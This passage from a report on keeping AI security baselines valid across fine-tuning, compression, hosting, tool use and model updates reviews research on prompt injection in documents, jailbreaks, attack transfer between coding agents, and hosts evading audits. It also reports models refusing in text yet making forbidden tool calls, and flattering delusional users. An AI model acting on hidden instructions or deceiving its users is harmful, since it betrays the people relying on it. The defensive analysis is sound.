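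Suppose two reference answers match at 30 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 32, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 22. Then *D* is 30 + 32 − 2 × 22 = 18. If the service were faithful, all three averages would be about the same and *D* would be close to zero. The shuffling in step 4 shows how large *D* can get by chance. With a 99% threshold, a faithful service fails about once in 100 tests.

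In simulations with known alterations, such as compression, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed from the weights Meta had released, some by as much as a different model would have. Every service from Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

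A failed test shows only that the answers differ. The cause could be a harmless optimisation, and the altered model might refuse more harmful requests than the original. A pass is also limited evidence, since the test misses some alterations and covers only the prompts used. If the insurer used Wikipedia prompts, it would learn little about how the service handles an invoice with hidden instructions, so it should include such invoices in the test.

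The insurer can't get reference weights for a closed model, but it can compare the platform provider's service with the model provider's own interface. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It tests three of these services, partly with harmful requests. On mathematics and science questions, one service's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. This paper too cautions that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful.

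A dishonest host could send only some requests to the real model, or try to recognise an audit and behave well during it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that makes this harder, because it needs just one answer per prompt and works with ordinary-looking questions. Its developers tried it on compressed, jailbroken, fine-tuned and entirely replaced models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software test works reliably against a determined host. The most informative signal is the probability the model assigned to each word, which a customer can see only if the service reveals it.

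### Tools and memory

Connecting a model to tools doesn't change its weights, so one might expect its safety to stay the same. For some ways of building an agent, it nearly does. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put six leading models through tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and appropriate refusal. The models answered directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. The analysis covered 60,112 answers:

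| Set-up | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% |
| ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using tools | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent: a second copy criticises the first answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce: the software splits the task, then combines the partial answers | 68.6% |

At least part of the drop in safety scores under map-reduce probably comes from how the tests work. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options before the model saw its part. Gringras found that changing a question from multiple-choice to open-ended could by itself move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points. The effect of map-reduce also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 15.5 points and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.8.

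The models in this study had a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and they used a tool in only about a quarter of the logged ReAct runs. The study is good evidence that a scaffold doesn't automatically make a model less safe, but none of these tools could move money or open a medical record.

Researchers who gave models such tools got worse results. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matching versions of the same harmful requests for a plain chat and for a model with simulated tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. They then looked at the requests that each model had refused in chat and counted how many led to an unsafe tool call:

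| Model | Refused in chat but unsafe with tools |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 10% |

Command R's low figure is less impressive than it looks because the model called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The versions with tools named specific tools and the chat versions didn't, so the wording could explain some of the gap. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) checked for this in a similar experiment with six leading models. Half of the prompts named the tools and half gave only the goal, which made a significant difference for only one model, GPT-5.2. The paper also found that models sometimes refused in their written answer but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the standing instructions told the model to check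 that each action was authorised.

Those instructions still helped a great deal. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of the test conversations, most of which used jailbreaks. The figure was 73% with safety instructions and 16% with instructions that encouraged tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80% with neutral instructions, 95% with safety instructions and 74% with instructions that encouraged tool use. Much of Claude's lead came from calling tools less often. Once they used any tool, all six models had similarly low scores. An insurer that tells its assistant to "always look up the policy first" may therefore also be affecting its security.

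Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 points. But with neutral instructions, leaks of personal data fell by 6 to 31 points for all six models. This protection doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, so it should keep working after somebody fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the model.

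*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that can read images refused fewer harmful requests when they used tools, on all three benchmarks in the study. One likely reason is that the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer partly restored refusals, and an application provider could easily try this.

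Results for one agent may not carry over to another either. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) replayed attacks that had worked on one coding agent against others. Data-stealing attacks developed on Claude Code worked on three other agents 78.6% of the time on average, while those developed on other agents worked on Claude Code only 32.3% of the time. A low success rate for replayed attacks may therefore partly reflect which agent they were developed on.

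There is less evidence about memory. Gupta and colleagues gave their models no memory, and the scaffolds Gringras tested didn't keep information from one task to the next. Memory gives an attacker more time. If the insurer's assistant saves notes about each customer, an instruction hidden in a March invoice could end up in those notes and affect a claim in June, when nobody is looking at the invoice. A test that starts every conversation with no saved notes can't detect this, so the insurer would have to plant an instruction in one session and look for its effects in later ones.

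### A rule for each change

| Change | What the recipient may inherit | What somebody must retest | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The record of where the original model and its data came from. Gaps in dangerous knowledge, if the provider filtered its original training data and the new data doesn't fill them. | Refusals and resistance to hidden instructions, for every new copy | The provider's attack success rates as a description of this model, and its signature on the weights |
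| Compression | The same record. At 8 bits, the provider's refusal rate as a first guess. | Refusals and resistance to hidden instructions, on the exact compressed file | The match with the provider's hash and signature |
| Another host | Trained behaviour, if the weights, template and settings are the same | Whether the service matches the reference, and how it handles tools and hidden instructions | The original host's filters, account monitoring, logs and promises about data |
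| Tools and memory | The provider's hash and signature, since the weights are the same. Its safety results for written answers, as a first guess. | What the model does with these tools, these standing instructions and this memory | Refusal rates from chat as evidence of safe actions |

A platform provider that makes several of these changes should test the model with all of them in place. Even if a compressed model passes in chat and an uncompressed one passes with tools, a compressed model with tools might still fail.

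Retesting can take many attempts. As a rule of thumb, the insurer needs to see about 300 attempts, all failed, to be reasonably confident that the true success rate is below 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change has doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 attempts on each version, even if the attempts are independent. An insurer that can't run that many should treat the rate as unknown and limit what the assistant can do.

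The company that changes a model is usually best placed to compare the two versions, because it has both. The insurer may have only the compressed copy, so it can measure how often attacks succeed but not whether compression raised that rate.

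## Keeping the baseline current after release

Even if the insurer and its platform provider change nothing, their copy of the model provider's baseline can become outdated. The model provider might update the model, so that the published attack success rates describe a version the insurer no longer uses. It might loosen a filter that was blocking harmless invoices, and let more hidden instructions through. It might retire the version that the insurer tested. Or somebody might discover a new attack, in which case the old test results are still accurate but no longer cover what attackers are likely to try.

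### Fixed versions and moving names

A hosted model can have two kinds of name. A fixed name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, identifies one release. A moving name, such as `gpt-5-chat-latest`, points to the release the provider currently assigns to it. A company that uses a moving name gets improvements automatically, but it also gets new releases before it has tested them.

A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to one fixed version. `claude-opus-4-5` has no date in it, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes it as another ID for the dated version, and both stop working on 22 January 2027. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked whether the undated name `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after its dated version was shut down, and whether switching to it was a safe way to migrate. OpenAI now lists the same shutdown date for both, so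 switching would not have avoided the shutdown.

Pinning a model version should keep the weights the same, but the filters, the fallback model, the provider's standing instructions and the servers can still change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Also in 2025, altered standing instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

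Providers can also change which settings are available. In the October 2026 version of its interface, Anthropic removed three settings, including "temperature", that control how random a model's answers are, and requests that use them now fail. If the insurer had set the temperature to zero to make its security tests repeatable, it would have to rewrite the tests and accept more variation in the results.

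Pinning a model version can also mean missing security improvements. A company that had stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have missed GPT-6 Astra's lower rate of unauthorised transactions. Pinning is best seen as a way to choose when to change models, with time to test the new one first.

### Measurements of changing behaviour

The best-known measurement of changes in model behavior, now mostly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions.

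*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that Chen and colleagues had tested the models only on prime numbers. Its own tests suggested that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so a change in guessing habits had looked like a loss of ability. The current version of Chen and colleagues' paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March model still scores 84%. The two results probably differ because the critics chose composites with no prime factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, many of which are even and so easy to recognize as composite.

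The critics' broader point was that a model's behaviour can change while its capabilities stay the same, which is a fair correction to headlines about GPT-4 getting stupider. But a model that has stopped recognising hidden instructions is just as dangerous to the insurer whether or not it still has the ability. The critics agreed that such changes can break products.

The 2023 comparison doesn't show that a fixed version changed, either. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different. The same is true of a later example with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models would try to persuade people of harmful things, and Google replaced the available version twice while the researchers were designing the test. On topics such as committing physical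 violence, the final version's rate of attempts was about 50 percentage points lower than an earlier preview's.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a large change in a model's behaviour while its name stayed the same. The researchers had another AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 scenarios, each lasting 20 turns, and graded ChatGPT's replies for behaviour such as flattery and pushing back. When they tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` in August and again in October, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. OpenAI can point this name to newer versions of the model, so the change didn't break a promise. The study didn't involve attacks, and its human graders agreed with each other only moderately. Still, a baseline that gave only this name would have been no use in October to someone who had tested the model in August.

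Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that hosts don't announce by sending the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first tokens of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the next 24 and flagged only very large jumps.

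Researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten companies they monitored. None was among OpenAI's 19 services, but Microsoft's Azure had two among its four, including one that affected OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a customer can't assume a platform is as stable as the model provider's own interface. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models, whose customers might have expected to know exactly what they were getting. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

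The method can't show what changed or whether it matters for security. One of the changes was probably a superficial difference in how the service split text into tokens. But checking a model every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, so the insurer could use the hourly checks to decide when to repeat its much more expensive injection tests.

Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed an alternative that needs only the answers. It searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They tried it on 131 services and found such prompts easily on most of them. However, the method relies on setting the temperature as low as possible, which Anthropic's newest interface no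 longer allows.

### What providers promise about version lifetimes

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise notice before they retire a model:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, and possibly only two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Earliest retirement date for current models | Not stated until OpenAI announces the retirement | Usually about a year after release |
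| How customers find out | Email, documentation and an optional shutdown date that software can read | Documentation, and email to active users of Anthropic's own interface |
| Main exception | Safety or compliance concerns | Some cloud platforms set their own dates |

OpenAI's notice periods are longer, but its list suggests that customers shouldn't rely on the minimum. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seem to be generally available models, would shut down on 14 January 2027. The announcement doesn't mention a safety or compliance reason. Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5.

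A model can also become unavailable without notice. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak for hacking led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. Anthropic now lists the model as active, but during the shutdown a company with no other tested model ready would have had to stop work or switch to one it hadn't tested.

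The insurer's platform provider may retire a model on a different date than the model's developer does. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, but Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* gave 1 May as the date on its data platform. An insurer that used the model through Snowflake but relied on Anthropic's date would have lost it six weeks earlier than expected. Make, a platform for automating office tasks, handled the change better. Its *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told customers which modules would fail, when, and what to use instead. In mid-2025, Microsoft's *Model retirements* warned that some models on Azure had a retirement date but no deprecation period before it.

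Retirement causes more trouble if the insurer has fine-tuned the model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers of its self-serve platform can't start new fine-tuning jobs. The insurer would have to reproduce the behaviour in the replacement another way, such as through standing instructions, and test the result from scratch. OpenAI also plans to shut down its evaluation tools on 30 November 2026, which is a good reason for the insurer to keep its security tests on its own machines.

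Neither company's retirement policy covers changes to filters or fallback models. These changes can affect security more than a new version does, so the insurer needs a contract term that covers them.

### From the finder to the application

Suppose a researcher finds that the model nearly always follows instructions written in a certain layout in scanned invoices. The warning would have to pass through several companies:

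1. **The finder reports the flaw.** This can be confusing because providers often have several channels. OpenAI (2025) has one process for security flaws, some of which get an ID in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software flaws. It sends jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour to separate channels. Its CVE policy doesn't mention prompt injection, which is unsafe behaviour that can also expose data.
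2. **The model provider checks the report.** OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, then investigates how serious the flaw is. Some other companies might close the case here. In *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, seven vendors excluded attacks that exploit "expected model behavior".
3. **The model provider limits the damage.** It can add a filter to its own service the same day, but for downloadable weights it has to train and publish a new version. In the meantime, OpenAI asks the finder to keep the details private and shares them only with "relevant partners".
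4. **The platform provider works out which services are affected.** It may have compressed or fine-tuned copies of the model under other names. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described the same difficulty with ordinary software, where inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect an upstream flaw to downstream products.
5. **The application provider decides what to do.** The insurer checks whether its assistant reads scans, and if so, whether to stop that or to take away the payments tool until a fix arrives.

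A platform provider that isn't a "relevant partner" may hear of the flaw only when the public does. Model providers have a reason to limit early warnings, because a warning sent to thousands of companies will soon reach attackers. With ordinary software, secrecy ends when a fix is ready. But a provider may never completely fix a prompt injection flaw, so if it waits for a fix before disclosing the flaw, it may never disclose it.

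The provider would do better to send an early warning that leaves out the attack itself. The insurer needs to know that scanned documents are currently unsafe for an assistant with a payments tool, and roughly when the provider expects to know more, but it doesn't need to know which layout fools the model.

Companies are also trying to share warnings about incidents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group, planned to analyse its members' incident reports, notify affected parties and identify recurring control failures. The alliance had more than 120 members about a week after its launch, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, so warnings about their models would have to come mostly from customers.

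### Why CVE fits models poorly

A CVE entry works well for a flaw that exists in some versions of a product but not others. A company can look up the ID, check whether it has an affected version, and install the corrected one. A model's weakness to hidden instructions isn't confined to particular versions in this way. An attack may succeed 8% of the time against one version and 2% against the next, and similar attacks work on other companies' models.

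NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE entry: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. It compares an application that lets a model act on malicious text to one that passes unchecked commands to a database, and argues that the entry belongs to the application. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model that an attacker has backdoored through its training data, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and remove.

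This argument is right about general weaknesses, since an entry saying that a language model sometimes follows hidden instructions would help nobody. It is less convincing for an attack that nearly always works on one version and hardly ever on the next, because the customer could then fix the problem by upgrading, which CVE helps people do. NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it benefits from a rule that assigns most flaws to applications.

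In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of its AI working group about when to assign a CVE ID. CVE Board minutes describe a draft guide from the same group, which covers prompt injection and emphasises that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

Vulnerability databases can also omit flaws in hosted services. OpenAI generally doesn't assign IDs to flaws on its own servers, because customers have nothing to install. But EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers, has a severity rating in the US vulnerability database. So whether a customer can look up such a flaw may depend on the vendor's policy. The insurer learns almost nothing about prompt injection from a scan that finds no known vulnerabilities in its model.

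### One report for several providers

People have proposed reporting systems that cover more than CVE does. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued for adapting the security industry's disclosure process to other kinds of AI flaws. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out that AI companies' reporting channels don't work together, a problem CVE's critics tend to overlook. They favoured defining a flaw broadly, as any conditions that allow a system to violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has done harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a central body could send reports to subscribers. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

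Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, have since built a tool for this. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same attack could plausibly work on both companies' models.

FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Its questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not accept such material and directs it to the appropriate authorities. It then produces a machine-readable report, which the finder can download or have sent to a choice of developers, security agencies and incident databases. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws,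 So We Built One* describes the website as a working demo. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* suggests that the tool could feed into an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that recent US federal initiatives have called for.

The tool could save a researcher from filling in several forms about the same attack, though Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also doesn't solve the insurer's problem, because a report about a base model wouldn't automatically reach everyone who built on it. The tool can notify the developers of several models, but the team has left handling flaws that spread through fine-tuning or reliance on another company's interface for future work.

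### Reports from applications

The insurer also has to warn the model provider about attacks, because it may be the first to see them. A claims handler might notice an assistant recommending payment for an invoice that lists no repair. The insurer can then find the hidden text that caused this, but only the model provider can check whether the same trick works on its other customers.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model version and how and where the user accessed it, but most forms only have a field for the model's name. The insurer's platform provider may hide the exact version, so the insurer should record whatever identifiers the service returns with each answer and ask the platform provider to add the rest before forwarding the report. The insurer should also reproduce the attack with an invented invoice, so that it doesn't send a customer's medical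 details to several other companies.

A short, reproducible report is more likely to get a reply. At the CVE Program's forum, speakers described security teams and volunteer maintainers struggling with duplicates, false alarms and long AI-written submissions. Reports can still lead to improvements. *It's the Thought that Counts* attributes part of Gemini's improvement to the paper's own research.

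The insurer should ask the provider for an answer as well as an acknowledgement. If the provider decides that the attack is expected behaviour, the insurer needs to know promptly because it will have to provide the protection itself.

### A routine for changes

The Cloud Security Alliance wants providers to repeat their independent assessments after "significant changes" and share the findings with stakeholders. But its examples of stakeholders are senior managers and compliance teams, and a provider can't judge which changes are significant for an assistant it has never seen. A simpler rule would be for providers to notify recipients of any change to something the baseline describes, and mark the notices that require action. The table shows how this could work for the insurer.

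| What happens | When the notice should arrive | What the insurer retests | Whether it can roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moving name is about to lead to a new version | Before the switch | Everything | Yes, by pinning the old version |
| The provider changes a filter, fallback model or default setting | Before the change, or the same day in an emergency | Attacks that the filter should catch, and harmless invoices that it might block | Only if the provider keeps the old configuration running |
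| The host changes its serving software or compresses the model | Before the change | Whether answers still match, then hidden instructions and tool use | Only if the host still offers the old set-up |
| The provider retires a version | Months ahead, with the date for this platform | Everything, on the replacement | Not after the shutdown date |
| Somebody finds a new attack | As soon as the provider confirms it | The attack and variations on it, once details are available | Only to a version that resists the attack |

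A useful notice can be short. Northlake, the fictional company behind Heron Office, might send this one to customers of its hosted service:

> On 17 November, we will replace the filter that screens tool results for Heron Office 2.1. The weights will stay the same. The new filter blocks fewer harmless documents but misses more attacks. Instructions hidden in emails succeeded in 31 of 1,000 attempts, up from 9 with the old filter. We have not tested scanned images. If your agent can change records or prepare payments, we recommend repeating your own tests before 17 November. You can keep the old filter until 31 January.

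The insurer then has to distinguish a real change from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first comparing a model with itself. If attacks succeed 2% of the time, two runs of 300 attempts each will average six successes per run, and a gap of five or six between them would be unremarkable. Without that comparison, the insurer might reject a good update.

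Kaplan also fine-tuned small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested them for behaviour such as seeking more power and helping with harmful requests. With reasoning switched on, one model seemed no worse than a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An overall score could also stay flat while particular kinds of behaviour changed. For the insurer, a sensible retest would go like this:

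1. Run the same attacks twice on the current version to see how much the results vary.
2. Run them on the new version, with reasoning both on and off if the service allows it.
3. Count different failures separately, such as leaked data and forbidden payments, and attacks in emails and in scans.
4. Process a batch of ordinary invoices to check that the assistant still works.

Before testing, the insurer should decide what results would make it reject the new version, because a team that has spent a month on a migration will be tempted to explain away bad results. It might reject any version on which a hidden instruction gets the assistant to prepare a payment, and investigate any other increase larger than the variation in step 1. It should keep the old version available until the new one has handled real claims for a few weeks.

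Sometimes the insurer will be unable to roll back, because the old version is no longer available or the provider has changed a filter for everyone. The insurer can prepare by building a switch that removes the assistant's payments tool but still lets it summarise claims. Staff would have to prepare payments by hand for a while, but the insurer could use the switch without waiting for another company to act.

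## What downstream developers receive and what they do with it

A provider's security information helps the insurer only if the provider publishes it and someone at the insurer reads it and acts on it. The provider may not publish its prompt injection results. The insurer's developers may choose a model without opening its system card, or they may read a warning about scanned documents and leave the payments tool connected anyway. Researchers have studied all three steps, though mostly in open-source projects and seldom with prompt injection as the main concern.

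### What providers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each indicator if it discloses enough about that subject. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public sources. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

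The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall probably comes from changes to the index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, and the researchers had made several of the old ones stricter. Only half as many companies wrote their own reports as in 2024, and those that do tend to score higher. The results for single indicators are more useful to a downstream company:

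| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The protections it added in the later stages of training | 8 |
| Its measures against theft of the weights | 8 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at the model's release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its protections work | 3 |
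| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of its protections | 0 |

Companies were much more willing to describe their practices than to publish measurements of risk. The exception is capability results, which help sell the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

Five other indicators cover protections for downstream use, such as whether the developer supplies or recommends defences against attacks to companies that build on its model. Scores on these indicators averaged 75%, the highest for any major group, and seven companies got full marks. But only three of those seven had published tests of how well the protections trained into their models work. The insurer could easily learn that a provider recommends a filter without learning how many attacks get past it.

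Other gaps affect how developers handle changes. At least six companies, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on a group of indicators that includes bug bounties, reports of security incidents and a process for outsiders to report flaws. Several companies, including Amazon and Google, didn't explain in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from their training data when the user asks for deletion.

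Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee openness about security. Alibaba and DeepSeek both released the weights of their models in the index, but Alibaba scored zero on risks and DeepSeek scored zero on downstream protections. These scores cast doubt on the European Commission's argument that open-source models already provide transparency. IBM, which also released its weights, scored 95 overall, the highest score in the index's history.

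Companies seem to disclose more when asked. Wan and colleagues report that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the index now disclose their measures for protecting weights, in part because the researchers asked. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. However, Amazon also aims its models at businesses and scored only 39.

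The index measures public disclosure without verifying its accuracy, and it leaves out whatever a provider shares privately under a contract or under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. It covers models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and has no indicator specifically about prompt injection. The insurer may well receive more information from its own provider than the index would suggest.

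### Finding what providers have published

Public information can be hard to find. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their manual search for the six companies that didn't write their own reports. On an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the team had missed. On an average of eight, it missed material that the team had found.

The team's specialists spent weeks on the work, and they mostly missed information about downstream matters, such as usage policies and protections. The researchers think information about how a company built its model tends to sit in a few long documents, which people read well, while downstream information is scattered over many pages. A developer at an insurer who has only an afternoon would presumably miss more.

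An agent could do much of the insurer's searching too, but somebody would have to check the results. The researchers' agent returned some material that only looked relevant, and recognizing it often took expertise.

### What developers check when they choose a model

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on pretrained models, surveyed another 86, and classified 874 entries in a public database of AI incidents. They recruited most of the interviewees through Hugging Face and the survey respondents through Prolific, a research recruitment site. The interviews took about an hour each and covered every stage of a project, from choosing a model to maintaining the finished product. They dealt with AI failures in general, including biased and unreliable answers as well as data leaks and attacks.

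In the survey, 87% of developers rated malicious use of their software as a very or extremely important concern, and the same share said so of data leaks. But only five of the 16 interviewees described looking up information about a model, such as research papers or benchmark results, and three described examining the data behind it.

Eight of the 16 relied on their suppliers of models, data or services to have prevented such failures. One said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." A company's reputation may be a reasonable guide to whether it trains its models carefully, but the insurer can't use that reputation to find out which filters run on its platform.

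A few checks were more thorough. One developer read model-loading scripts to look for malicious code, and preferred models in SafeTensors, a file format that holds weights but no executable code. Another read a random sample of the data.

Most of the work came later. Fourteen interviewees tested for failures during development, though some only tried a few questions and read the answers. A few questions is far fewer than the roughly 300 attempts the insurer would need to be reasonably confident that hidden instructions work less than 1% of the time.

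The developers surveyed agreed most strongly that poor documentation and a shortage of staff were obstacles, with both scoring 4.26 out of 5. In the same survey, 85% agreed that the lack of suitable tests and benchmarks was a problem. One interviewee said that published benchmarks often don't match a project's tasks, and another said there was no metric for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Gao and colleagues also cite earlier research that found model cards were missing information and lacked detail.

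Vague rules caused trouble too. One developer's team was barred from using any "untrusted third-party library", but the rule didn't define "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. A platform provider told to keep its baseline in "alignment" with the model provider's would similarly have to interpret "alignment".

The survey is better evidence that poor documentation is a common complaint than that it is the worst problem. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements the researchers had written, and ten of the 11 obstacles scored between 4.00 and 4.26. The survey also left out practices that fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned, including looking up information about a model. The evidence that few developers do this therefore comes from the 16 interviewees, some of whom may not have thought to mention it.

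Developers who want better documentation from their providers don't always write it for the companies they supply. Depending on the type of failure, between 24% and 34% of respondents gave low priority to keeping their own clear documentation. About 13% never collected users' feedback about failures. If the insurer bought its assistant from such a company, it might not receive the provider's warnings, and its reports of attacks might not reach the provider.

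The incident data can't show whether it would have helped if developers had read the documentation more closely. About 28% of the 874 incidents involved malicious use, but the database only covers harm that outsiders noticed and doesn't record which documents the developers had read.

### What developers report

Developers also discuss security problems in public after they have started using a model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 2.2 million discussions from projects with linked pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code. A classifier, which the researchers had trained on posts they labelled by hand, marked 312,868 of the discussions as related to security. The researchers then analysed a sample of 753 and sorted what they found into 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution:

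| Theme | Mentions of issues | Mentions of solutions | Most common group of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | Incompatible files, frameworks or hardware |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 | Unsafe or outdated software packages |
| Model | 164 | 33 | Harmful or uncontrolled output |
| Data | 77 | 6 | Exposure of sensitive data |

The paper doesn't report what share of the issues developers solved, and readers can't calculate it from the table. A "solution" could be a suggestion nobody tried, and the solution to an issue in one theme often belonged to another. In one case, attackers could deceive a model with images that changed when software resized them, and the proposed solution was an ordinary check on the software's inputs. Still, the shortage of solutions for models and data is striking. Nguyen and colleagues observe that developers tend to treat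 the model as a black box and work around its flaws, for instance by rewording prompts.

That is partly because they have little choice. A developer can replace an outdated package in an afternoon but usually can't retrain somebody else's model. Only the provider can say whether it knows about a weakness, whether a fix is coming and which workaround it has tested.

Several of the discussions concern things a baseline should cover. Developers reported a chat template that marked the user's turn with ordinary text, so an attacker could type the same text and the model would mistake it for an instruction. They also found that misspelled prompts easily got past a prompt injection detector. Others complained about software that sent their documents to an outside web service without notice. An insurer that planned to rely on that detector, or to process medical reports with that software, would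 have wanted to know about these problems beforehand.

The 312,868 posts cover more than vulnerabilities, because the researchers defined security to include anything that makes a system unavailable, such as a crash caused by an unsupported file type. About 13% of the posts they checked by hand were not about security. The data also leaves out the private support channels where customers of closed models would normally report problems. Little of this discussion reaches formal records, as only 320 of the posts had a link to a CVE entry.

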